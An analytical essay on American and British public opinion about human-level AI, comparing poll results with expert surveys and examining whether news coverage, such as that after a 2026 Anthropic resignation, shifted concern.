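In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that machines would do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the typical person. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median answers were 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, the forecast reached 50 percent in 2026, compared with 2061 for the AI researchers surveyed in 2016. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious than the rest, but still expected such machines much sooner than the researchers did.

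The researchers' definition was stricter, covering every task instead of almost all, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained much of the 35-year gap. They wrote that they had found similar results in a 2017 pilot that used the researchers' own definition. But the pilot definition they quote requires computers to complete tasks "as successfully as the average human can", which is also easier to meet than the researchers' definition, so the pilot does not settle the matter. Toby Walsh's 2017 comparison is better evidence because his readers gave much earlier dates than his experts for the same definition.

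Americans also gave early dates in an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, which the consultancy Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent expected "expert-level AI" within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 75 percent thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, 15 percent thought something would prevent it, and 10 percent were unsure. The 15 percent includes people who expected governments to stop it, so the share who thought it was technically impossible was probably smaller.

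People expect much less of AI when a pollster names particular jobs. In a survey that ended on 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, now and a decade from now. Each person rated 15 of the 22, chosen at random. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, at least as good as the professionals.

| Work | Now | In a decade |
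|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% |

The share rose by an average of only four percentage points over the decade across all 22 kinds of work. A majority expected AI to equal professionals by 2036 at five of them: translation, software, weather forecasts, stock-market forecasts and personal recommendations.

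These answers are hard to reconcile with Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, in which about half of the respondents expected expert-level AI within two years. The poll's description of such AI included managing corporate strategy without human help, yet only a third of YouGov's respondents thought that in ten years AI would run a business as well as a professional. The samples were different, but the contrast resembles the one between researchers' answers about tasks and about occupations, perhaps because people again think more about the difficulties when asked about a concrete job. Many people probably have no settled forecast and form one when asked.

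*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 56 percent of American chatbot users in May 2026 thought AI models were smarter than themselves, up from 49 percent in early 2025. This doesn't amount to believing in human-level AI as most surveys define it, since a nurse could think a chatbot is smarter than she is and still doubt that any machine could do her job.

The best figure from outside the United States comes from Britain and is three years old. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* reproduces a YouGov result from October 2023, in which 50 percent said robots would be able to develop higher intelligence than people in the future and 19 percent said they would not. YouGov runs a similar survey in America, where, according to Our World in Data, one possible answer is that robots "will never be able to" do so. This is as close as any regular public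 poll comes to asking whether human-level AI is possible. Even before the advances of 2026, believers in Britain outnumbered disbelievers by more than two to one. Disbelief was still far more common there than among Müller and Bostrom's experts, although the word "robots" may have made the British respondents think of a different machine.

### The same questions to the public and to experts

Comparisons between experts and the public are more reliable when both groups answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both its expert panel and members of the public its spring 2026 questions, and Dreksler and colleagues did the same in their 2024 survey on subjective experience in AI.

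| Question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds that AI completes eight-hour software tasks (median) | 2037 | 2030 |
| AI's importance by 2040, where electricity is 8 and agriculture 9 (average) | 7.25 | 8.06 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% |
| AI will make people better at difficult decisions | 36.9% | 58.3% |
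| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Even odds that an AI has subjective experience (median) | 2050 | 2050 |
| Chance that no AI ever will (median) | 25% | 10% |

In the 2026 answers, the public expected AI to be less capable, less important and less beneficial than the experts did. In 2018 the public had been more optimistic than the experts about capability. About half of Americans still expected expert-level AI within two years in autumn 2025, so the reversal does not mean that the public lost confidence while experts gained it. It more likely comes from what the question asked about, since a software task that takes a person eight hours is concrete, like the jobs on YouGov's list.

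Experts and the public were equally pessimistic about relationships, and only the superforecasters were noticeably less so, at 50.9 percent. The researchers and the public gave similar dates for when AI systems would have subjective experience, but the public thought it more likely that this would never happen. Forty-one percent of the public said developers should never build such systems, compared with 17 percent of the researchers.

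In 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in North Carolina found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* reports that the public was considerably more negative than experts about AI's effect on curiosity, creativity and decision-making, but that the two groups were similarly concerned about empathy, mental well-being and people's sense of purpose. The experts had answered about six months earlier, so news in between could account for some of the differences. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing an episode on a Pew Research Center comparison of the two groups, notes that they agree in not trusting the government or companies to regulate AI.

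It would therefore be wrong to describe the public simply as more frightened than experts, or as more sceptical.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters conducted surveys in September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most detailed questions about danger.

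| Pollster | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | The pace of AI development in the US | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac | AI's effect on their day-to-day lives | More harm than good 53%, more good than harm 34% |
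| Quinnipiac | Which concerned them more, people who use AI to harm humanity or AI agents that do so by themselves | People 52%, AI agents 33% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

None of these questions measures belief in human-level AI. Concern depends on both how likely a person thinks an event is and how bad it would be, so someone who gives extinction a 2 percent chance can reasonably answer "very concerned". Fewer people agree when the question is about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from the start of that summer, in which 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. The title's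 "don't care" overstates this result, because voters can also care about issues outside their top two.

People can also fear AI that is nowhere near human level. A program that helps terrorists design a virus would threaten human survival even if it could do nothing else. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about human misuse than about AI acting alone. That spring, 1,087 Americans described their feelings about AI in their own words for Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026). Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation.

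People can also expect human-level AI without fearing it. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the typical respondent thought machines would more likely than not outdo people at almost all work within ten years. Only 34 percent expected such machines to harm humanity on balance, including 12 percent who chose the worst answer, which mentioned possible extinction.

### Experiments with headlines and experts

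To find out whether news changes opinion, researchers can show different stories to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. People saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. This is evidence against some critics' fear that doomsday stories would distract people from problems such as biased software.

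Experiments show that headlines can change how worried people say they are. But participants answered in the same session as they read the headlines, so the effect might not have lasted. They had also agreed to read what the researchers showed them, while most people never see most stories. If, to use invented numbers, a headline worried an extra 5 percent of its readers and a fifth of the public read it, the share of the public who are worried would rise by one percentage point, which no ordinary poll would detect. A month of similar headlines could have a larger effect, or readers could stop noticing them.

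Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, but belief that human-level AI is possible may respond differently to news coverage. Hardly any studies seem to have tested this. About 31 of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed (12.4 percent) were survey experiments, and AGI barely featured in studies of any kind.

There is even less evidence on expert messages. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested arguments for taking catastrophic risks seriously. One argument relied on warnings from the AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and it was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. This is at most a hint that the same expert can persuade one part of an audience but not another, because people who call an argument convincing have not necessarily changed their minds. Quinnipiac's finding that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI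 companies is consistent with this.

Bryson Gillette unintentionally provided another hint about whether hearing experts' views changes public opinion. Before the questions on superhuman AI, all respondents read that many AI researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few then said such a rapid step was likely. Because everyone read the same text, we can't tell how many would have said so without it, but it clearly did not persuade most people. Severin Field's experiment with short warnings to AI researchers offers no stronger evidence.

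Researchers could run a better experiment cheaply by telling one random group the result of the AAAI's question on scaling, showing a second group a quarrel between two named experts, and telling a third nothing. They could then ask everyone whether human-level AI is possible, when it might arrive and how worried they are, and ask again a month later. If the quarrel made people less sure than the survey result did, the difference would measure the harm done by reporters' habit of quoting one expert from each side.

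### Opinion before and after the news

Without experiments, researchers can compare polls over time with what was in the news. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that pollsters have repeated few questions about AI for long enough to make this comparison. The best series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned.

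| Date | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Public concern about AI jumped by 14 points in the first half of 2023 and then stayed level for three years. News coverage may have contributed to the jump, since AI news and warnings had both multiplied after ChatGPT's launch, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for themselves in those months. The plateau is hard to explain simply, because news coverage and AI progress both continued after 2023. Perhaps the people whom news could worry were already worried, or perhaps a question with three broad answers misses people who move from mild concern to dread.

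September 2026 looks like a natural test of whether news coverage changes opinion, since the warnings from Coxon and his colleagues received heavy coverage within days. Quinnipiac has the most useful figures because it asked the same question before and after the warnings. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good, up 11 points from a year earlier. In late September the figure was 53 percent, so opinion did not visibly change after the warnings, and the rise had already happened by then.

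Answers about the pace of development also show no jump. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, 63 percent said "too quickly". YouGov (2026) got 71 percent in early May, and AP-NORC got 64 percent in late September. Pew had more unsure respondents (16 percent). With unsure respondents excluded from both polls, Pew's share is 75 percent and AP-NORC's is 65 percent. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so this gap doesn't show that Americans grew calmer.

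These comparisons could still miss a real effect. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls of that precision is about 4 points (2.9 × √2). A shift of three points, which would be millions of American adults, could easily go undetected. Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for the question about human survival, so the 73 percent cannot show whether the warnings raised concern.

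Groups can also move apart while the average stays the same. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov found Democrats only 5 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was 22 points (76 percent against 54). By then, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes, President Trump had pushed back against a slowdown. If Republicans followed him and Democrats followed the people raising the alarm, the same news would have moved the two parties in opposite directions. However, the polls came from different organisations, so some of the widening may be due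 to their methods.

### Other reasons opinion might change

The effect of news coverage is hardest to separate from the effect of the advances themselves. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on the same September day that Coxon announced his resignation, so a person who became more worried that month might have been reacting to either. Very few people can judge a proof about fluid flow, so most learned of the advance from the news too. Coverage that informs people of a real event is different from a slanted story that creates a belief the facts do not support.

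Personal use of AI, which gives people evidence that no journalist has selected, has grown quickly. The share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and Rainie and Anderson found that 65 percent used a chatbot every week by May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2025. This growth could explain why more users think AI is smarter than they are. It doesn't explain growing pessimism well, since users mostly told Rainie and Anderson that AI had improved their skills. Using AI doesn't consistently reassure people either. CBS News (2026) suggested in May that younger Americans were less likely to expect job losses because they know AI better, yet AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about AI's pace than those over 60. Enthusiasts also adopt a technology first, so users and non-users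 may have differed before the users tried AI.

Fear for jobs has risen, although general concern about AI has not. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. This fear may be part of the reason for Quinnipiac's 11-point rise, because people would count a lost job as harm in their day-to-day lives. Greater knowledge of AI is a less likely reason, since 45 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said they knew a great deal or a good amount about it, compared with 47 percent a year earlier.

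People mix these influences. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, said his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody". He could have formed both ideas without reading news stories about AI researchers, although he may have read some.

Readers can also influence newsrooms. Some of the British reporters whom Brennen and colleagues interviewed had readership targets, and an editor who sees that frightening stories about AI attract readers has a reason to order more of them. Coverage and concern would then rise together even if the stories changed no reader's mind. To see which rose first, researchers would need polls every week or two. Pew has asked its question about once a year, and the wave of stories that followed Coxon's resignation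 began and peaked between two of its surveys.
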